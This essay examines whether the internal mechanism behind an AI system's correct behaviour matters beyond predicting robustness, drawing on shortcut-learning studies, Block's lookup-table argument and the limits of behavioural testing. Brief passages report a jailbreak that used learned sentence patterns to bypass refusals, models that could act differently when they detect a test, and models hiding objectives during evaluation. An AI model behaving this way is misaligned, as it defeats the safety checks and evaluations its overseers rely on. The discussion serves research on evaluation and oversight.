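# Whether the mechanism behind an AI's correct behaviour matters in itself or only as a predictor of robustness

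## Correct behaviour and the different ways it can come about

Two AI systems can give the same correct answers but work differently inside. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much that difference matters. Some think it matters only because a system that reaches its answers in an odd way may start to get them wrong when conditions change, when someone attacks it, or when it becomes more capable. Others think the difference would matter even if no mistake ever followed. The dispute affects how people should test AI systems before relying on them, and it draws a good deal on older philosophical work on knowledge, intention and moral credit.

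Suppose a hospital tests two software assistants for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Both give the correct advice on all of the same thousand written cases, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone. Assistant A responds to the symptoms, while Assistant B recommends emergency care whenever the page has a table of vital signs at the top. B's advice is correct because the urgent cases in this collection happen to come from a department whose forms include that table.

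B is invented, but real systems resemble it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where pneumonia was far more common. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every X-ray with pneumonia ranks above every X-ray without it. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that used only the hospital of origin scored 0.861 on the first set. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of those images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner.

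The better evidence that the network did use the hospital as a cue, and not just that it could, comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two training hospitals while keeping the overall rate fixed. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana (0.732) as on images from the training hospitals (0.739). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is hard to explain unless the network was relying on which hospital an image came from.

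The problem is not limited to X-rays. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 result by D'Amour and colleagues that a single training procedure can produce models that perform equally well on held-out test data but differ from one another under stress tests.

### What "mechanism" covers

A system's mechanism is whatever inside it produces its behaviour. In the narrowest sense, the word refers to internal computation, meaning what the system extracts from its input and how it uses that to reach an answer. Researchers describe this computation in terms of circuits, connected parts of a network that carry out some step, and variables, the quantities the network tracks.

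A network can hold a piece of information and make little use of it. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave 60 triage cases to three open language models, sometimes asking for a free-text answer and sometimes adding a block of multiple-choice instructions. In both formats, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, while they processed the case, whether it was an emergency. Just before a model chose its letter, that signal was weaker, and the internal features the team had identified as medical were inactive. In two of the models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured push towards one letter or another. These features correlate with the answer but have not been shown to cause it, and the team leaves open whether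 clinical information it did not measure also differed between the formats.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) accordingly distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. To establish reliance, researchers have to change the cue, keep the clinical content the same, and see whether the prediction changes. Assistant A may well encode the page layout too, but its defining feature is that its advice stays the same when the layout changes.

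People also use "mechanism" for goals or motives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's reason because his desire for it caused him to go. An assistant could likewise read the symptoms exactly as A does because it aims at the patients' recovery, because it aims at high ratings from the doctors, or because it recognises that it may be in a test (evaluation awareness). The estimate of urgency is one component, which can serve any of these ends. A goal can simply be the result a system keeps steering towards as circumstances change, so talk of goals need not imply that software wants things as Larry does.

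A system's stated reasoning, the explanation it writes out, is another output, and the computation that produces it may not be the one that determined the advice. B could take its recommendation entirely from the table at the top of the page and still write "crushing chest pain, so emergency care" under it, an explanation that might be medically sound.

A system's training history explains how it came to have its mechanism, but does not determine which mechanism that is. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On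 strings where the rules disagree, such as ")(", some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few went by the first bracket alone. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule depended on the training settings and on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things such as the network's starting state.

### Deviant routes

Davidson gave the standard example of a right result reached by a wrong route in his essay "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought, Davidson wrote, "might so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold". The climber's wish would then have caused the result he wanted, but he would not have let go intentionally, because the wish caused it in the wrong way.

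In an AI system, a deviant route is a mechanism that produces the correct behaviour in a way the designers did not intend. B takes a deviant route and A does not. The comparison with the climber is loose in one respect, because the way his grip fails departs from his own intentions, while B's mechanism departs from its designers' intentions.

The word "deviant" can suggest more than it should. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the philosopher Keil points out that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains doesn't exist in nature. He compares the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wanted them. He adds that every course of events departs a little from what people planned, so somebody has to decide which departures count. Likewise, calling B's route deviant means that it doesn't match a human plan. That mismatch could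 even be welcome, if a network found a sign of illness that doctors had overlooked.

A deviant route differs from what medical imaging researchers call shortcut learning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* defines a shortcut as an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation and that fails when someone removes it, reverses it or uses the system in a different setting. The definition of a deviant route should not include failure in this way, because the philosophical dispute is largely about deviant routes that never lead to a mistake.

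One family of explanations for what is wrong with the climber's route appeals to sensitivity. A man who lets go on purpose would act differently if he noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, while a man whose hands go slack from nerves would not. B has the same defect, since its advice stays the same if the heart attack is replaced with a sprained ankle and the table is kept. This explanation locates the fault in a disposition, meaning what a system would do for a given input, whether or not the input ever occurs. If it were complete, someone who knew all of a system's dispositions would have nothing important left to learn about its mechanism. Harry Frankfurt's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that in a real action something guides the movement while it is under way. That looks more like a fact about the process itself, though guidance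 may also turn out to consist of dispositions.

### Three views of the two assistants

On the *outcome-only view*, people should judge an AI system only by its behaviour and its effects, so A and B deserve the same judgement so far. If B later sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, that mistake will count against it, but its reliance on tables will not. On this view, anyone who is worried should run more tests.

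On the *predictor view*, the mechanism matters only because it helps to predict behaviour nobody has observed. Someone who holds this view will prefer A, since other hospitals use other forms. But if they were certain that urgent cases would always come with the table, they would have no complaint against B.

On the *intrinsic view*, the mechanism matters in itself, even if it makes no difference to future behaviour. B would still be the worse assistant even if the forms never changed, because its advice, though correct, would not be based on anything about the patient. Some defenders of this view draw on the idea of moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for a right action because of its reasons for acting.

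A cue that always accompanies the illness is at least somewhat realistic. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and a network could learn to expect pneumonia in any image from a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues think that models that exploit common medical practice in this way might generalise well but have limited clinical use, presumably because the doctors who ordered the scan already knew that the patient was seriously ill. Even someone who judges a system only by its outcomes can object to this, because accuracy is only one of those outcomes.

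If the forms never changed, A and B would behave alike for ever, but their dispositions would still differ, because B *would* go wrong if a form without a table turned up. A defender of the intrinsic view might therefore mean that such dispositions matter even if they are never triggered, or might make the stronger claim that a difference in mechanism would matter even if two systems behaved alike on every possible input.

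### Kinds of value

A mechanism "matters" if it has some kind of value, and the three views differ over which kind. Something has *instrumental* value if it is a means to something good, and *evidential* value if it is a sign of something good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of a medical test result that is good because it indicates good health, though it does not make the patient healthy. On the predictor view, the mechanism can have both kinds of value. A's way of working will produce good advice at the next hospital, and finding that an assistant works like A is evidence that it will give good advice there.

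Value of either sort derives from something else. According to the encyclopedia, if someone finds a shorter way to the same end, nothing of value is lost by dropping the intermediate steps. On the predictor view, then, if a set of easy tests could forecast a system's behaviour as well as an inspection of its internal workings, there would be no reason to carry out the inspection.

*Final* value is the value something has for its own sake. Many philosophers have equated it with *intrinsic* value, but Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), distinguish the two. They use "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and they discuss philosophers who argue that some final value is not intrinsic. A favourite example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If it is valuable for its own sake,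 that is because of its history, so an identical pen without that history would lack this value.

Despite its name, the intrinsic view requires only that A's mechanism have final value, or value for its own sake. A's mechanism seems good because it fits A's advice to the patient's actual condition. That fit is a relation, not an internal property of A, but this alone does not refute the view. Usefulness may also be compatible with final value. Christine Korsgaard suggests that people value beautifully enamelled frying pans for their own sakes, but "under the condition of their usefulness". If that is coherent, proof that A's mechanism is useful does not show that it is *merely* useful. Defenders of the intrinsic view must still explain what value the mechanism has apart from its usefulness.

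### Three kinds of stress

A mechanism's usefulness as a predictor depends on how far future conditions will differ from the tests. *Distribution shift* is a change from the kinds of input seen in training or testing to other kinds. For B, a move to a second hospital with plainer forms would be enough to count as one.

Language models show milder versions of the same problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with physicians on written triage cases, then reworded the cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 91.7% of the original decisions, and the physicians were right on 90.5%. When the patient's account became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. A new tone might change the medical picture, so the team repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority verdict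 stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across four kinds of rewording, which changed either tone or gender, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. The models are old, and the results show that wording affects their decisions, but not what inside the models causes this.

*Adversarial pressure* comes from inputs chosen by someone who wants the system to fail. A visitor who knows B's habit can put a neat table of vital signs above a description of a sprained ankle and jump the queue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a similar habit in language models, which can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject and answer from the pattern. They trained models on factual questions in which each subject had its own pattern. When they swapped key words for their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the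 models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. The models mostly failed to give it when the pattern was filled with random words. In a separate case study, the team used such associations to bypass chat models' refusals of harmful requests.

A *capability gain* is an increase in what the system can do, through further training, scale or tools. If the hospital lets B dispatch ambulances as well as give advice, B's dependence on tables can affect dispatch too. Unlike a new form or a hostile visitor, a capability gain changes the system itself, so it might also replace a deviant route with a better one. Shaib and colleagues saw no sign of this between models of 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When a question about one subject came in another subject's sentence pattern, accuracy fell by 51 points in the smallest model and 54 in the largest.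 However, they had built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Their result is a reason not to rely on growth to fix a deviant route, but it is only weak evidence about what much larger models do with links they pick up on their own.

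## The view that only behaviour counts

Defenders of the outcome-only view argue that a triage assistant affects patients only through what it does. If two assistants always give the same advice, the same patients will live or die whichever one is used, and it is hard to see whom a difference in mechanism could harm. Defenders can still accept that odd mechanisms cause trouble, since testing can reveal it. The pneumonia network did worse on X-rays from Indiana, and researchers found this by testing it on those X-rays, without looking inside it.

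Several well-known positions in philosophy and AI research seem to support this view. They are about different things, and each is more compatible with the idea that mechanisms matter than it first appears.

### Four claims that look alike

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a person from drowning does the right thing, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant performs a different act, since the rescue is only the first step of something far worse than leaving the man to drown. He held that the morality of an act depends only on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do, and not on the motive, which is the feeling that makes him will it. He added that the motive does affect how people should judge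 the agent, "especially if it indicates a good or a bad habitual disposition".

This doesn't fully support the outcome-only view. An intention is inside the agent, and if the tyrant dies on the beach, nothing he did will distinguish him from an ordinary rescuer. Mill also cares about motives mainly because they are signs of useful or hurtful actions to come, which is the predictor view applied to people. His argument does support a narrower point. When B sends a patient with a heart attack to emergency care, the advice is right even though B relies on the table of vital signs.

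Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Most later versions ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. Turing regarded success as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, because a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly. He also wanted to allow for machines that work even though their engineers cannot explain how, which fairly describes today's neural networks.

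Turing defended the game partly by arguing that people can't feel one another's thoughts either, so they adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". But he also compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He seems to have cared about that difference, but he expected a good examiner to detect it.

A similar idea now guides attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed six principles for such definitions, the first being "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argued that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its impact. They rejected Turing's game as a measure because language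 models already passed some versions of it and because it often shows how easy people are to fool. Their focus on capabilities rests partly on the tools available in 2023. In a footnote, they allowed that research on the inner workings of networks might make it possible to measure processes too, and that such measures could be relevant to later definitions of AGI.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) keep the focus on what a system accomplishes. Yet they want examiners to use private questions, because a system that has already seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. How the system reached its score matters to them as a predictor, since memorised answers are little use on new problems. They also distinguish capabilities from propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such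 as how readily it takes risks. They leave a full account of propensities to other work, although they consider it critical for decisions about deployment.

The boldest of the four claims is about moral status, which a being has if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher defends what he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should give the robot the same status. He allows that consciousness might ultimately give a being its status, but argues that people can only infer consciousness from behaviour. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. You might decide he was faking if you saw him sprinting down the street the next day, but that evidence would also be behaviour.

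Danaher, however, defines "behaviour" broadly enough to include every observable pattern, even the workings of the brain. He thinks outward behaviour comes first, because neuroscientists have to ask people what they feel to learn what a pattern of brain activity means. But a network's circuits could also count as behaviour under this definition, and an ethical behaviourist could examine them. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critical reply, argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, facts about a robot's construction should count too, since a cry of pain is weaker evidence of pain if it is found to come from a recording.

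### Three meanings of "behaviour"

People who want to judge a system by its behaviour may mean any of three things by "behaviour". The narrowest is the *record so far*. A and B have given the same advice on the same thousand cases, so they are equal by this standard. But the record alone is an odd standard, because people buy a triage assistant to help with future patients.

Behaviour can also mean *everything the system will ever do*. In this sense, B was just as good as A if the hospital never changes its forms, but was worse all along if a form without a table turns up next year and B sends a seriously ill patient home. The verdict on B could therefore depend on a decision about forms made after the purchase. This is not absurd, since outcomes do depend on such decisions, but a buyer can't use it to choose between A and B today.

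In the broadest sense, behaviour includes all of a system's dispositions, whether or not they are ever triggered. A and B differ in their dispositions even if the forms never change, since only B would send a patient with a sprained ankle to emergency care because of a table. Someone who judges by dispositions can therefore prefer A without knowing anything about how either assistant works internally. Turing's interrogator, who may ask anything, is best understood as sampling these dispositions, and so is Danaher's observer, who keeps checking whether the friend's limp is consistent.

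This is the most defensible form of the view, but nobody has ever seen all of a system's dispositions. Testers see a record of its behaviour and have to infer the rest, and once they are inferring, it isn't clear why they should refuse evidence from inside the system. An outcome-only theorist could answer that such evidence is unreliable or too expensive, but that is an empirical claim about today's tools and may stop being true. Whether the mechanism would add anything to a complete list of dispositions is a separate question.

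### Block's lookup machine

Some philosophers hold that a system's behavioural dispositions determine even what kind of mind it has. Michael Dummett, for example, thought that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language in all essential ways would have as good a claim as a human to know that language's theory of meaning, however different its internal mechanism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against this kind of view of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

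Block first improved his opponents' position. The definition he attacked is that intelligence is the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He preferred "capacity" to "disposition" because a paralysed person, or a machine that believes it is better off playing dumb, can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently. His argument then goes as follows:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people can type in an hour.
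2. In principle, a large team could therefore write down all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. Block imagines the team giving the replies that his Aunt Bertha might give.
3. A machine could store this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's answer, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It can thus respond sensibly to anything that anyone types within the hour.
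4. This machine is not intelligent. Block compares it to a toaster.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Block needs only one kind of processing that cannot amount to intelligence, and he thinks that looking up replies in a table is one. He doesn't claim that an intelligent being has to work like a human. He would still call Martians intelligent if we made friends with them and then learned that their minds processed information very differently from ours.

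One objection is that the machine couldn't exist. Block calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he admits is arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginable exception is enough to refute it.

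The lookup-table objection works against a definition of thinking, but Turing probably wasn't offering one. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. The size of the table supports that claim, because no real machine could store all those conversations. A machine that gets through a long and varied interrogation must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. Short tests are weaker evidence. Block suggests that a much smaller table might do as well as most people if its designers added some tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that mostly picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary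 asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Another reply is that the conversation does reveal intelligence, but it is the intelligence of the people who wrote the table. The test then works, and the judge is wrong only about where the thinking took place. Block agrees that the intelligence is theirs and thinks this supports his case. In his example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones is certain to score one point out of two, but none of the skill is his. The analogy is imperfect because Jones would play badly against a single grandmaster, so his dispositions do reveal his lack of skill, and B resembles Jones more than it resembles the table.

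Block's argument doesn't depend on anyone having written the table. He adds in a footnote that if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. This answers the reply, but premise 4 then rests on the intuition that processing so simple cannot be thought.

McDermott, a computer scientist, distrusts that intuition. He asks us to allow that a program may one day model a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert that program, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies, with no team of writers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. He thinks people find the machine stupid because they look at the small search program and ignore the enormous table. Block concedes that intuitions about a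 related case, creatures run by little people inside them, are too easy to manipulate. He reports William Lycan's remark that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and might well conclude that nobody was having an experience.

McDermott's argument is good but not decisive. Converting a program into a table preserves its replies but not necessarily everything else about it. If intelligence consists in working things out, one could say that all the working out happened during the conversion and that the finished table only stores the results. But Block can't say exactly what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and admits he wishes he could say more.

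*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. The machine can't respond after the hour is up, and it has no information about events since its programmers finished work. McDermott adds that judges who compared their conversations might notice that one table governed them all. Block answers the first two points by saying that the programmers could write a longer table or have the machine imitate a castaway who has missed the news, and that people can't talk for ever either. These answers seem fair, but they mean that the machine matches a person only within limits that somebody set in advance.

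Block's argument survives only as a point about definitions. Anyone who shares his verdict on the table should reject the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity for sensible replies. Behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence, and may be very good evidence for machines that could actually exist. Block is deciding what deserves the word "intelligent", and he doesn't argue that a thinking machine is better than a table. A defender of the intrinsic view would still have to explain why intelligence in his sense matters if the replies are the same.

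### A complete table of safe replies

The mechanism may not matter in itself for safety. Suppose the hospital buys a third assistant, C, a table in which excellent doctors have written down the best advice for every description of a patient up to a certain length. C doesn't think, but it is hard to see why a patient should mind. It even has some advantages over A: it has no goals of its own, an inspector can read any entry, and correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. If the doctors' entries were better than A's advice, a hospital that cared only about its patients' safety should choose C. So Block's conclusion about intelligence doesn't carry over to safety, because a system with no intelligence could still be as safe as anyone could wish.

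Safety also calls for a different notion of behaviour, based on what a system is disposed to do rather than what it can do. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that intelligence concerns what systems can do, while alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also concerns what they must *not* do. Block moved from dispositions to capacities because a genius who plays dumb is still a genius. But an assistant that can give safe advice and doesn't is not safe. C's table would list its dispositions in full.

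Even a perfect table of replies doesn't determine how a system will respond to being changed. Suppose that A and C give identical advice on every input, and then a common drug turns out to be dangerous. A's engineers might be able to teach it this one fact and have its advice change wherever the drug is relevant. Each of C's entries is easy to correct, but its owners would have to find and rewrite every affected one. This practical difference gives people who hold the predictor view a reason to care about mechanisms, but it doesn't support the claim that mechanisms matter in themselves.

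The bigger problem is that nobody could write C. Turing agreed that rules of conduct for every eventuality appear to be impossible, even for traffic lights, which might show red and green at once. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences, a figure Block chose arbitrarily, there are 10^75 possible five-sentence descriptions of a patient. If all eight billion people alive wrote one entry a second for as long as the universe has existed, they would finish fewer than 10^28. The doctors would also have to judge whole conversations, since a reply that is harmless by itself can be a step towards something harmful, such as the tyrant's rescue.

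Any assistant that a hospital can buy therefore generalises from a limited number of examples to all other cases. A and B generalise from the same thousand cases in different ways, and we cannot tell from those cases alone which way an assistant has learned.

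## How a mechanism predicts behaviour that has not been tested

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the limits of testing with three imaginary agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround a bridge. The first agent avoids lava wherever it is. The second steers by the guardrails and goes wrong without them. The third aims to save steps, so it takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a shortcut through the lava where they are not. All three behave the same way in the tests, but only half of the layouts have guardrails after deployment.

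Santos-Grueiro also proves that if two systems behave alike on everything a test covers, no score based on that test can separate them. This is close to a truism, because Santos-Grueiro assumes that such pairs exist and doesn't show how often training produces them. But it explains why another thousand cases from the same department would not help a hospital choose between A and B. According to the predictor view, this limit of testing is the only reason to care about mechanisms.

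### The screening-off argument

Let D be everything a system would do on every input it will meet, and let M be its mechanism. The central argument for the predictor view is that

P(harm | D, M) = P(harm | D).

The bar means "given". Someone who already knew D would not change their estimate of the harm on learning M. Philosophers say that D *screens off* M from harm, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm but tells you nothing new if you already know the air pressure. In full, the argument goes as follows:

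1. A system can do harm only through what it does on the inputs it meets.
2. So anyone who knew D could ignore M when estimating harm.
3. Nobody knows D in advance, and M is evidence about it.
4. So M matters only because D is unknown.

Premise 1 is plausible for harm to patients. It even covers the visitor who studies B's mechanism and puts a table of vital signs above a description of a sprained ankle, because that page is one of the inputs B will receive. But it leaves out harm to the system itself. If an AI system could suffer, two systems might always give the same advice while only one of them suffered, and we could not tell which from D.

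Step 2 follows if the system in use is still the one that D describes, which may not be true for long.

The first half of premise 3 is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. But it also describes current methods of explaining models' outputs as unreliable, so M is largely unknown too. People have only partial readings of M from imperfect tools, and these readings have to remain accurate in the same unfamiliar conditions that the system faces.

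*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that such tools could become a "test set for safety", showing whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in use. Encouragingly, a tool trained only on the model's activity while it processed text also worked when the model processed images, though the study warns against inferring much from this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sensibly requires that claims about a model's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive if they are to be used in evaluation.

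The weakest part of the argument is the word "only" in step 4. The earlier steps concern harm, so the conclusion that M matters in no other way requires a further premise, that nothing else about a system matters. People who hold the intrinsic view reject that premise, so the argument can't refute their view. It does give people who care only about consequences a reason to care about mechanisms.

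### New inputs and changed systems

Distribution shift and adversarial pressure bring new inputs to the same system. When the hospital moves B to a department with plainer forms, B does not change, and a complete D would already contain its advice on those forms. Capability gains, retraining and compression instead produce a new system with its own D. Engineers make these changes by altering the system's internals, usually its parameters (weights), so two systems with the same D, such as A and the table C, may respond differently when changed.

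The clearest demonstration uses pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that draws a skull and trained another with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

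The team then varied the weights one at a time. In the bred network, this often changed the skull in an orderly way, such as by altering the height of its mouth or making it wink, while in the trained copy it produced meaningless distortions. The bred network seems to use the same information for both sides of the face, while the copy builds the skull from disorganised pieces.

Kumar and colleagues think that a network like the copy would also be worse at learning new things, but varying single weights doesn't test this, and the networks are tiny. Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, as if it had separate methods for one skill. Such errors are harder to find in larger models, but the team points out that this could happen even if the internal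 disorder remained.

Work on *unlearning*, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model, provides better evidence about retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network that had been trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The pattern was the same when the team replaced Korean with multiplication and division. Nearly identical outputs on these texts don't guarantee the same behaviour on every input, but the difference that would worry a developer appeared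 only after more training.

Compressing a model can also restore knowledge it seemed to have lost. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had supposedly unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values they would have had without it. However, *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects survive the same kind of compression.

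*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) also shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on the same misleading cue as before. A hospital that fine-tuned B on its own cases therefore could not assume that B had stopped relying on tables. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning may make a model less safe even when all the examples are harmless.

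Not every internal measurement helps predict what a changed system will do. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared language models that were equally good at predicting text but performed differently on later tasks. The models that did better on those tasks were "flatter", meaning roughly that small changes to their weights changed their predictions less. However, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that flatness did not reliably rank fine-tuned models with equal prediction scores.

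The screening-off argument would hold again if D included everything the system would do after every possible change, because M would then be redundant. But most of these additions would describe systems that don't exist yet, and what those systems would be like depends on M and how somebody changes it. A simpler reply is to test the system again after each change. Anyone who had questioned the compressed models about Harry Potter would have found the problem without looking inside. Retesting works if the developer controls the change and has time to test, but not if a customer downloads a model and retrains it at home. Even in that case, M is useful only for predicting harm.

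### What an internal check is worth

Suppose that one in ten triage assistants reaches its answers by a fragile route. Fragile assistants pass every ordinary test but give bad advice in 20% of deployed cases, while robust ones never fail. The hospital can't use ordinary tests to find out which kind it has bought, because both kinds always pass. The expected failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

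Suppose that 100 of 1,000 assistants are fragile, and that an internal check flags 80% of the fragile ones and, by mistake, 10% of the robust ones. It flags 80 fragile assistants and 90 robust ones, so about 47% of the flagged assistants are fragile. Of the 830 it clears, only 20 are fragile.

The alternative is to run twenty tests that reproduce deployment conditions. A fragile assistant has a 0.8 probability of passing each test and a 0.8²⁰ probability, or about 1.2%, of passing all twenty. About one of the 100 fragile assistants would pass all twenty, along with all 900 robust ones.

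| What the hospital knows | Chance that the assistant is fragile | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It passed the ordinary tests | 10% | 2% |
| It also passed the internal check | 2.4% | about 0.5% |
| The internal check flagged it | 47% | about 9.4% |
| It passed the ordinary tests and twenty realistic ones | 0.13% | about 0.03% |

The internal check is informative, but realistic tests are much better here. Just seven passed tests would reassure the hospital slightly more than a clear result from the check. The check also doesn't make any assistant safer. The average failure rate across flagged and cleared assistants is still 2%, so the hospital benefits only if it acts on the result. If it rejects every flagged assistant, more than half of the assistants it rejects will be robust.

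If fragile assistants failed in only one case in 10,000, the hospital would learn almost nothing from twenty passes and would need about 15,000 to match a clear result from the check. That failure rate may be tolerable in a triage assistant that doctors supervise, but not in a system where a single failure could kill thousands of people.

Realistic tests are also harder to make than the example suggests, because using data from a new source is not enough. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer questions about a text. They found that some of the out-of-distribution tests in use were worse at revealing reliance on known shortcuts than a simple test on familiar data, partly because the same shortcuts also worked on the new data. If the second hospital's forms also have tables for urgent cases,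 B will pass there too.

Tests can also be unrealistic because the system can tell that they are tests. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this can change its behaviour. Let I be how much information the system's observations give about whether it is in a test, and let V be the difference between its behaviour in tests and in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then V ≤ √(2I). If nothing distinguishes the tests from real use, I is zero and the system's overall behaviour must be the same in both. But small clues could still allow a sizeable difference, since an I of only 0.005 allows a V of 0.1.

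Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar distinction in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They think behavioural tests can establish that a system has an ability or is robust within stated bounds, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. They add that tools for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

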